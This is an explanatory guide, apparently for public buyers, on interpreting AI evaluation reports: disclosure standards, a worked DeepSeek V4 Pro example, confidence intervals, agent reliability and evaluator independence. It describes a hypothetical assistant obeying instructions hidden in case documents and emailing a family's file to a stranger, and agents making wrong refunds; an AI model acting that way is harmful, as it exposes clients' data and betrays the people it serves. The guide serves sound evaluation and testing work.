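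STREAM is the most concrete of these standards. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and produced a list of 28 questions, with a three-page template for developers and a scoring guide for outsiders grading a developer's report. Some questions are alternatives, with one set for human graders and another for automated ones, so at most 23 apply to any one test. One question, which the other standards treat lightly, is what result would have led the evaluators to a different conclusion. STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse. It measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test could score full marks if its designers described it fully. McCaslin and colleagues also note related proposals, including Audit Cards, which record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as resource limits and independent review.

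For a buyer, STREAM is probably the best starting point despite its subject. Few of its questions depend on chemistry or biology, and someone without statistical training can answer most of them by searching the report. A buyer would have to add questions about tools, permissions and filters.

NIST is filling some of the gaps with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It opened a second draft for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much more people can do with the system than without it. The Network excludes uplift studies, although an agency asking whether an assistant makes caseworkers faster or more accurate is asking about uplift.

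### How much of this reaches the reader

Reed and colleagues checked three company reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 questions, at least one report gave at least a partial answer for some test, and for eight, at least one gave a full answer. No single test covered that many. The best test in the o3 report at least partly answered 11 of 20 applicable questions, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report more than 5 of 19.

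Seven questions were not answered by any company. None of the companies printed an example test question, described its elicitation in full, or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Some of the other gaps would have been easy to fill, since the benchmark's original paper often gave the number of questions or the scores of human experts.

The three people who made the comparison had also helped to write STREAM. The company reports predate STREAM, so the companies had not broken its rules. Before finalising their assessments, the three sent them to the companies for objections. They had picked these reports because they were among the most detailed of the time, which suggests that the average report was worse. But they believe that reporting has become more detailed over the years, and the test settings stated in Anthropic's September 2026 card partly support this.

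Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations, and built a tool that flags what each result lacks. To count as repeatable, a result only had to report the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, plus details of the software and limits if the test involved an agent. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of these settings, and 93.9 percent lacked the temperature. For agents, the test plan and the limits were always missing.

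Outside evaluators recorded more of the basic test settings than developers did, but still few of them. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where the database had results from both, developers had recorded none of these settings and outside evaluators had recorded 16.6 percent.

These figures may overstate how much is missing, because the researchers drew on leaderboards, software logs and community contributions, and could have missed settings that an evaluator printed in the appendix of a long PDF. Their other main finding is that the typical benchmark has documentation for 10.7 percent of the fields they looked for, or three out of 28. But they had a matching description card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so that figure partly reflects gaps in their own database. The finding about settings is more reliable, and it means that a buyer who takes a score from a leaderboard will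 almost never learn there how the tester produced it.

This matters more because different testers often disagree. Only 1.8 percent of the pairs had results from more than one party. Of the 181 groups of results where several organisations reported the same metric, 94 showed a gap above the 5 percent threshold set by Reuel and colleagues. They did not adjust for chance, so it accounts for some of those gaps. Without the settings, a reader cannot tell which of the remaining gaps come from differences in method and which from errors.

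### A worked example: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre (since renamed, and now abbreviated CAISSI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. It published a report of a few pages on May 1, concluding that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. The table compares that report with the entries above.

| Entry | What CAISI recorded | What remains open |
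|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Implied by the findings: to place the model's ability and cost against US models | Which decisions the results should inform |
| Construct | Ability in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics | What counts as ability within each area |
| Tasks | Nine named benchmarks from a suite fixed in advance | Why these nine |
| Data and date | Which sets are non-public; the three maths contests carry their year | The age of most other tasks |
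| Prompts | DeepSeek's recommended system prompt | The wording of the task prompts |
| Elicitation | Recommended settings, maximum reasoning, a standard agent, a token budget for each agent test | Whether the testers tuned anything further |
| Attempts | Nothing | Whether a score reflects one attempt or several |
| Scoring | Percentage of tasks solved; a warning that its ARC-AGI-2 average differs from the official method | How partial credit on PortBench became a percentage |
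| Human checks on graders | Nothing | Who or what marked the open-ended science answers |
| Exclusions | Two benchmarks left out of the cost comparison, with reasons | Whether any single tasks dropped out |
| Failures | Technical trouble in one rival model's run; DeepSeek's cyber score estimated from a subset of tasks | The size of the subset, the reason for it, and what the wrong answers looked like |
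| Withheld | PortBench is not public; a description will follow | A sample task |

This record is much fuller than those behind most public scores, and its entry on tasks turned out to matter most. DeepSeek's own technical report, using benchmarks DeepSeek chose, put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released about two months earlier. CAISI's suite put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Because CAISI had committed to the suite beforehand, readers can dismiss the suspicion that it picked tests because the Chinese model would fail them.

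A buyer can learn more from the separate scores than from the headline. DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three maths contests and on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems. It was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond, another science test, and five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test. It fell well behind on only three benchmarks: 32 percent against 46 on CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), 44 against 60 on PortBench (rewriting software tools in another programming language), and 46 against 63 on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). The last two use non-public tasks. These scores give an organisation little reason to prefer Opus for science questions but good reason to prefer it as a programming agent.

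CAISI combined all this into one number with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The odds of success are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, so a stronger model's odds exceed a weaker model's by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds. Opus 4.6 got 999 and DeepSeek 800, so the method gives Opus about three times DeepSeek's odds on every task, including the maths problems where DeepSeek did slightly better.

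A single number cannot show how two models' strengths differ. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry, that data from AI benchmarks often differs from the human test data the standard techniques were designed for. The overall score also depends on how the areas are weighted. CAISI weighted its five areas equally, so the cyber area, where DeepSeek's score is an estimate from part of one benchmark, counts as much as the three maths contests together.

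The two empty entries limit what a buyer can do with the results. Without the number of attempts, a buyer can't tell whether a one-point gap on GPQA-Diamond is meaningful or how consistent the model is from one attempt to the next. CAISI did check its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on that benchmark, which makes a faulty installation unlikely.

All four models also ran at maximum or near-maximum reasoning, so the results are closer to the most they can do than to their performance in everyday use. The cost comparison also differs from everyday use, because it counted only the tasks that both models solved, while customers pay for failures too. On that basis, CAISI found DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

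### Withholding details without hiding the test

CAISI had good reason to keep PortBench's tasks private, because publishing them would have risked contamination. ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of their questions, because a developer can generate similar ones from those that are published. Evaluators can then use the unpublished questions as a control. If a model does much better on the public ones, it was probably trained on them.

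MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes an environment that NIST, a US government agency, set up in July 2026 to test developers' models on data the developers never see. Developers get their scores and a comparison with other models. Organisations with expertise in a field can also contribute their own data and learn how leading models perform on it, which could suit an agency that has good test cases but no laboratory. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

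Misuse is the other strong reason for secrecy. Questions that test whether a model can help make a weapon may contain the instructions for making one, and attackers can use a list of successful jailbreaks until the supplier fixes the weakness. Commercial value is a weaker justification. Reed and colleagues suspect it may be one reason developers say so little about elicitation, and a buyer is entitled to push back on that.

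When evaluators keep test questions private, even for good reasons, outsiders cannot check whether a question is fair, whether its answer key is correct, or whether it is relevant to the buyer's work. Evaluators can reduce this problem by describing the test while keeping its contents private. ISED suggests that evaluators publish how they created and validated the data, its general characteristics, and perhaps some invented examples. Reed and colleagues recommend printing one real question with the dangerous part blacked out, such as the name of a pathogen, and think a single example poses little risk of contamination. For details that have to stay private, McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

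DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with NIST's testing centre, comes fairly close to this. Scale withholds the questions, but FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* still reports that there are 600 of them, that experts wrote them and reviewers with doctorates checked them, and that one type asks how to synthesise a protein. Scale also disclosed that around 30 models averaged about 50 percent accuracy, and that the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Outsiders can learn a good deal from these details without being able to train a model on the questions.

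ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developers or owners, who need the full account of any weakness to fix it. It does not list buyers. A public agency can reasonably ask for the version meant for trusted bodies, under a confidentiality agreement, because it will be running the system when somebody tries to exploit a weakness. A private firm has a weaker claim and may have to settle for the public version.

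Even the public version should contain an entry for every test. The entry for the county's assistant might state that the testers hid instructions in 200 case documents, that the assistant obeyed six of them, that the testers are withholding the wording because the weakness has not been fixed, and that the supplier has the full set. The county could ask the supplier for more, but it could not judge from the entry alone how inventive the attacks were, so it would still have reason to commission some of its own before giving the assistant access to email.

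## How much confidence the numbers allow

Even if a report describes its method in full, luck can account for several points of the score, because the testers might have picked other questions and the model might have answered differently on another day. In an example from ISED, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 89 percent, so its true success rate on questions of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

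### Working out the interval

A reader can check such an interval with two numbers from the report: the share of correct answers (p̂) and the number of questions (n). The Wilson formula, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the agency's statistics handbook, sets out, gives the two limits:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84. With 83 correct out of 100, the arithmetic goes like this:

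1. p̂ + z²/2n is 0.83 + 0.0192 = 0.8492.
2. Under the root, 0.83 × 0.17 / 100 is 0.001411 and z²/4n² is 0.000096. They add up to 0.001507, whose root is 0.0388. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0761.
3. The bottom line is 1 + 0.0384 = 1.0384.
4. The limits are (0.8492 − 0.0761) / 1.0384 = 0.7445 and (0.8492 + 0.0761) / 1.0384 = 0.8911.

Many reports use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which gives 75.6 to 90.4 percent here. The two formulas give similar intervals in the middle of the scale, but the simple one is unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. In the county example, the assistant obeyed hidden instructions in 3 of 100 attempts. The simple formula puts the failure rate between −0.3 and 6.3 percent, but a rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is too low. The Wilson interval runs from 1.0 to 8.5 percent.

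*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that the 95 percent in a 95 percent confidence interval describes the method. If many studies used this method, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true value, provided every assumption behind the calculation held. People often misread the figure as the chance that one particular interval contains the true value. That mistake usually does a buyer little harm, but the condition about assumptions matters a lot.

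Testers most often break the assumption that the questions are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error (the usual measure of a score's imprecision, and the basis of the interval) tripled. A laboratory that asks ten questions about each of 20 case files may similarly have closer to 20 independent observations than 200. Miller therefore recommends that reports give the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

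Mistakes of this kind appear to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found this year that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Comparing 83 with 87

Suppose a second model gets 87 of the 100 questions right. Its interval runs from 79 to 92 percent and overlaps heavily with the first model's. ISED says that when intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better. That is true of these two scores, but overlap alone isn't enough to show that there is no such reason.

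The better check is an interval for the difference. For two separate sets of answers, the standard error of the difference is √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100), or about 5 points. The interval is therefore 4 ± 9.9 points, from −5.9 to +13.9, so either model could be better. If each model had answered 1,000 questions with the same percentages correct, the separate intervals, 80.5 to 85.2 and 84.8 to 88.9, would still overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference would run from 0.9 to 7.1 points, which is fairly good evidence that the second model is better.

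When two models answered separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if their confidence intervals don't overlap. It isn't significant if one model's interval contains the other's score, as 74 to 89 contains 87. Any other case requires a significance test.

Methods that treat two models' scores as separate samples waste information when both models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and comparing the models question by question cancels out that shared difficulty. Suppose two models answered the same 500 questions and scored 83 and 87 percent. Treating the scores as separate samples gives an interval for the difference of −0.4 to 8.4 points. But suppose the detailed results show that both models got the same 405 questions right and the same 55 wrong, the first model alone got 10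 right, and the second alone got 30 right. Using these results narrows the interval to between 1.5 and 6.5 points.

A reader can check this without the formula by ignoring every question on which the models agreed. If the models were equally good, the other 40 questions would split between them like coin tosses, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tries. On ISED's 100 questions, a 4-point gap might come from 5 questions that only the second model solved and 1 that only the first did. Six coin tosses split at least that unevenly more than a fifth of the time, so even a paired comparison would not show which model is better.

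Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how much accounting for statistical uncertainty can change a decision. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points in programming and 2.7 in multilingual mathematics, while Galleon leads by 2.5 on a harder mathematics test. Only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from chance after pairing the two models' answers to each question and grouping translations of the same question, although the raw scores make Dreadnought look like the better buy. The programming test has only 164 questions, and the multilingual test has 250, each in ten languages.

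Miller also calculates that evaluators need about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true gap of 3 points four times out of five, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. This assumes reasonable values for how much the models vary and agree. With 198 questions, the smallest gap they could reliably detect is 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, or 7.5 points if each answers every question ten times. A buyer choosing between two products on a test of 100 or 200 questions should treat small gaps as ties and decide on price or contract terms.

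Many published comparisons don't meet this standard. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, notes that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

The paired comparison requires the results for each question. Public reports seldom include them, but a buyer can ask for a spreadsheet with a row for each question and a column for each attempt, with each cell marked right or wrong. If the questions are secret, the evaluator can list them by number instead of showing their text.

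### The benchmark's own questions and similar new ones

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a benchmark score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions like them. If a model always gives the same answers, one run shows its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because the testers might have happened to choose easy questions.

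Suppose a test has 100 questions whose difficulty, for the model, is spread evenly from hopeless to certain. Using Miller's figures for such a test, the 95 percent margins are:

| Attempts per question | Margin for these 100 questions | Margin for similar new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 8.0 points | ± 9.8 points |
| 10 | ± 2.5 points | ± 6.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 5.7 points |

More attempts at each question eventually remove all the uncertainty about performance on the 100 questions, but less than half of the uncertainty about performance on new ones. Only more questions can reduce the rest. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. The exception is when evaluators want to study the model at a low temperature.

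Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using simulated data and results from 22 leading language models. The results came from three common tests: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the choice of method hardly changes the estimated scores but does change the widths of the intervals around them. For benchmark accuracy, the usual simple average with its standard error gives too wide an interval. For generalized accuracy, that interval is valid, and running several trials per question narrows it.

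A generalized linear mixed model narrows the interval further. The technique is standard in other fields and resembles the item response method CAISI used for DeepSeek. It treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, so it can estimate performance on questions that were not in the test. The narrower interval depends on additional assumptions about how question difficulty is distributed. If those assumptions are wrong, the interval is misleadingly narrow, although evaluators have some ways to check them with this technique.

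I think the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy is the report's more useful contribution for buyers. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A supplier can then truthfully claim to have beaten a rival on the test, but the buyer has no good reason to expect better answers to similar questions.

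The mixed models also show differences between tasks whose average scores look identical. The tested models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results on the table problems, where more of the variation was between questions. Failures on the logic task would therefore be harder to predict.

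Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions similar to those in the test. A confidence interval cannot show whether a county's case files are similar to the questions on a science exam.

### Failures that never appeared

A report may state that the testers ran 300 trials and saw no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the data don't rule out a rate of about 1 percent. Drug safety specialists use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples above 30. If nothing went wrong in n cases, the upper 95 percent limit on the risk is 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

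The trials must also be independent. If testers ran each of 30 letters through the assistant ten times, it is safer to use n = 30, which gives a limit of 10 percent. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 40 of the 300 trials were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish speakers is 7.5 percent.

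Confidence in the result also depends on how thoroughly the testers checked for failures. A script that searches outgoing emails for the word "confidential" will miss a family's address sent to a stranger, and the report will still show zero failures. The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Attackers keep trying new wordings, so 300 clean trials against known attacks set no upper bound on how often a new one might succeed.

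### Averages that hide a weak group

A precise average can be badly wrong for some of the people a system serves. Suppose an assistant answers 855 of 900 questions correctly in English and 60 of 100 in Vietnamese. The overall score is 91.5 percent, with an interval from 89.6 to 93.1. A Vietnamese-speaking caseworker could not tell from those figures that two in five Vietnamese answers are wrong. The face recognition products that led to the first model cards had the same problem.

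Reports should give the number of questions and the confidence interval for each group that matters to the buyer. Small groups have wide intervals. The Vietnamese score, for example, could be anywhere from 50 to 69 percent, though even 69 percent would be a reason not to use the assistant for that work. Smaller gaps need more care. If an evaluator tests 20 groups that are all equally well served, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one group's score will differ from its true value by a statistically significant amount at the 5 percent level. A surprising result in one group is therefore a reason to test that group again with new questions.

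Testers' labels may not identify the groups that matter. NIST found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, while the question writers' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted which questions the models got wrong. A buyer who expected a system to cope with "easy" cases and struggle with "hard" ones might have assigned human reviewers to the wrong cases.

### Graders' errors and larger samples

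A larger sample reduces error from chance, but not error from a grader that makes the same mistake every time. The earlier grader's 3 percent false alarm rate turned a true refusal rate of 2 percent into a measured 5 percent. With 100 answers, the interval runs from about 2.2 to 11.2 percent and just misses the true rate. With 100,000 answers, it narrows to 4.8 to 5.1 percent, around a figure more than twice the true rate.

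Evaluators can correct for this if people have checked a sample of the grader's verdicts. Subtracting the 3 percent false alarms from the measured 4.94, and dividing by the remaining 97 percent, gives 2 percent again. But the correction depends on how precisely the human check measures the false-alarm rate. If people checked 200 ordinary answers and found 6 false alarms, the rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.4 percent, and the corrected refusal rate anywhere from zero to about 3.6. The size of the human check matters more here than the size of the test, and a report should state both. *A Calibrated Instrument* also summarises work by Feng and colleagues (2026), who developed a way to allow for grader error when certifying that a failure rate is below a set tolerance.

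Answer keys can also be systematically wrong. τ-bench tests an agent in the role of a customer service worker, and an earlier study found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Running those tasks more times would not remove the errors.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that evaluators who automate grading tend to drift towards testing abilities that software can easily score. For example, a checker can confirm that a summary contains the right dates, so the test ends up measuring dates when the buyer wanted to know whether the summary was fair to the family. The network's members suggest using automated tests for screening and having people review results periodically.

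### Whether an agent succeeds every time

Average accuracy is a particularly poor guide to agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Of the two earlier models that averaged 60 percent, the steady one would succeed five times in a row on 60 of the 100 tasks, and the erratic one on only about 8. Researchers call the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed pass^k, unlike pass@k, which requires only one success.

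In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA (165 tasks for a general assistant) and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

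| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs gave the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs | Low for all models; agents chose similar actions but varied the order; smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rewording instructions, making tools fail and changing data formats | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats; many still stumbled over rewording |
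| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results and separated successes from failures | The match improved noticeably; on GAIA, separating successes from failures did not |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the commonest violation |

Outcome consistency is the measure most useful to a buyer. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists averages from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, an average of 0.80 means that the outcome varied on between 21 and 31 percent of the tasks.

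An agent can also score well on consistency by failing every time. The least accurate agent in the tracker solved 16.7 percent of its tasks and still scored 0.80, higher than several agents that solved more than 60 percent. A consistency score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

The main finding is that accuracy rose rapidly over 24 months while reliability improved only slightly. Two of OpenAI's models show this pattern on 26 τ-bench tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* records 60.3 percent accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* records 79.5 percent and 0.829. That is very few tasks by Miller's calculation, so the 0.034 rise in consistency could easily be chance. The gain in accuracy is less likely to be chance, though its size is uncertain. The models' ability to tell their successes from their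 failures improved more than their consistency did. Given one success and one failure, GPT-5.5 had been more confident about the success 72 percent of the time, against 57 percent for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for guessing. That still isn't good enough for a county to let the assistant decide which cases need a human.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of agents' work, that they used only one software setup for each, and that a language model did the safety grading. Their overall score also depends on weights they chose. They left safety out of it so that an agent couldn't offset a rare disaster with good marks elsewhere, and buyers could usefully do the same in their own scoring sheets. An early version of the consistency formula wrongly gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five counted the same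 as three. Readers outside the team spotted the error, and the numbers above come from the corrected version.

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on a task will pass five out of five attempts more often than not, so five attempts can miss its failures. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) pools the results of all the tasks to estimate how success rates vary between them, and its estimates from five attempts per task closely tracked a reference based on 80. Pooling gives a better picture of the whole set of tasks, but a buyer who cares about one task, such as closing a benefits claim, should still ask for many more attempts at it.

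In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same researchers asked NIST to build these measures into its guide for benchmark tests. They want reports to include:

- scores for each of the four dimensions beside accuracy
- the variation between runs on each task
- the change in performance when the wording or the data format changes
- the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were

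They also want evaluators to publish transcripts, since the wrong refunds on τ-bench would not have shown up in the final scores. The evidence in the comment, which they called preliminary, came from 14 models and predates the corrected formula, but the requests don't depend on the exact numbers. A buyer can include all four requests in a call for bids without waiting for NIST.

### Confidence in the overall conclusion

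When an evaluator reports "moderate confidence" that a system is fit for a task, they are judging the whole body of evidence, and no formula can derive that judgement from the confidence intervals. METR's view of Anthropic's risk report is a judgement of this kind. Readers easily confuse this sense of confidence with the statistical one, because a report full of narrow intervals makes its evaluators look sure of their conclusion.

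The precision of an estimate and an evaluator's confidence in a conclusion can differ widely. A test with 10,000 exam questions can measure a score of 83 percent to within 0.7 points, and an evaluator may still doubt that the score has much to do with casework. If the assistant emails a family's file to a stranger in one of five trials, the interval for that failure rate runs from 4 to 62 percent, which is almost useless as an estimate. The evaluator can still be very confident that the assistant shouldn't have access to email, because even 4 percent would be far too high.

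Evaluators have to attach each judgement of confidence to a specific claim. Readers can't check "high confidence in the system" because it is too vague, but they know which evidence to look for if the claim is "high confidence that caseworkers will catch most errors in draft summaries". The evaluators should then name the findings they considered, including contrary ones, and explain how they weighed them. They should define words like "moderate", since two laboratories may use them differently, and mention any disagreement within the team. They also have to state the assumptions that no interval covers, for instance that the test letters resemble the county's post, that the grader's mistakes are small, and that nobody chose the analysis after seeing which version looked best.

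The claim should also specify how much checking people will do. Princeton University's researchers note that 90 percent accuracy may be acceptable when a person reviews each result and inadequate when the agent acts alone. A usable statement for the county might express moderate confidence that the assistant can draft summaries that a caseworker reads against the file, based on 400 summaries from 200 files. It would give no opinion on unreviewed use, which the laboratory did not test, and express low confidence in the assistant's handling of Vietnamese. Testing 300 more files could raise or confirm that level of confidence.

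## Who did the testing, and who controls the report

A statement such as "moderate confidence" helps a buyer only if the evaluator could see the relevant evidence and was free to publish its view. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that help from AI was much of the reason. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* describes an unusually open review, with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. But Anthropic removed parts of METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that the missing parts included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

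METR took no fee, so it was independent in that respect, but the company under review decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A report can be called "independent" even when the company has that control, so a buyer has to ask who paid, who chose the questions, what access the testers had and for how long, who could edit or delay the report, and whether unfavourable results had to be published.

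### Five questions about independence

Who paid for the testing is the easiest thing to check. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, which means Accenture's testers will work inside Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture wrote a harsh report, it would therefore be criticising both a paying client and a supplier its staff rely on. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but said neither source exists yet.

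Some evaluators refuse payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit takes no fee for the pilot and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and desk space. METR is funded by donations, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that developers give it access and tokens (the units they use to meter model use). Refusing a fee removes one kind of pressure, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation still risks not being invited back.

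The choice of questions can matter more than the funding, because a supplier can get an honest and favourable report by picking a topic on which its product does well. The supplier usually picks the testers too. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a buyer should know that the supplier had a say in who did the testing.

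A clean result means more when testers had more access and time. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. That is probably long enough to judge the tests, but not to follow a model through its training. Testers who had only API access for a few days and found nothing wrong may not have had enough time to find a problem.

Control over the text has been the most contested of the five. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, weeks after both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some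 evaluators had progressed. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Delay deserves a separate question, because a supplier can hold back a report until it has replaced the model.

Finally, someone with the right to publish a report may choose not to. If a supplier commissions ten tests, keeps the right to approve publication, and releases only six favourable reports, a buyer who finds all six will think the supplier has a perfect record. The buyer's best protection is to ask the supplier for a list of every outside evaluation from the past year, including unpublished ones, and to ask each evaluator whether it had secured the right to publish before it knew the results.

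### What Audit Cards ask for

In 2025 a group of researchers turned questions like these into a form. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argued that even a technically sound evaluation can mislead if readers don't know its circumstances. They drew on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, and asked for six kinds of context:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record
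- what they evaluated, why, and which changes would make the findings obsolete
- how they ran the evaluation and how to read the scores
- what access and resources they had, such as whether the safeguards were on and how much time, money and computing they could use
- the integrity of the process, meaning how the testers came to be selected and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how a reader can get a mistake corrected

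For all six, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All of this can go in a section of an existing report.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. No report scored above 1 on access. Seventeen scored zero on integrity because they disclosed nothing about how the evaluators were selected or paid. These included all seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute), who have the most reason to disclose this. The three exceptions were all developers' own documents. Twelve reports gave some detail of the evaluators' expertise, but only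 three gave their background.

Like STREAM's, these scores measure disclosure, not quality. The sample is also small, and practice has improved since. METR now publishes a statement about redactions, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the cases it noted, nothing missing was important to its conclusions. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A buyer can send a less prominent laboratory the six headings as a one-page questionnaire. The integrity line takes five minutes to fill in, so a refusal to answer is a reason for doubt.

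### Current arrangements at Anthropic, OpenAI and CAISI

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives evaluators more access than any other publicly known arrangement. Anthropic compares it to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because outsiders cannot see the risks in time. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners have legal authority to be there, while METR is there by invitation.

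Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company wants from evaluators, including expertise and independence. It defines independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the developer and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture seems a poor fit for that description, because Anthropic pays it and it builds software with Anthropic's tools.

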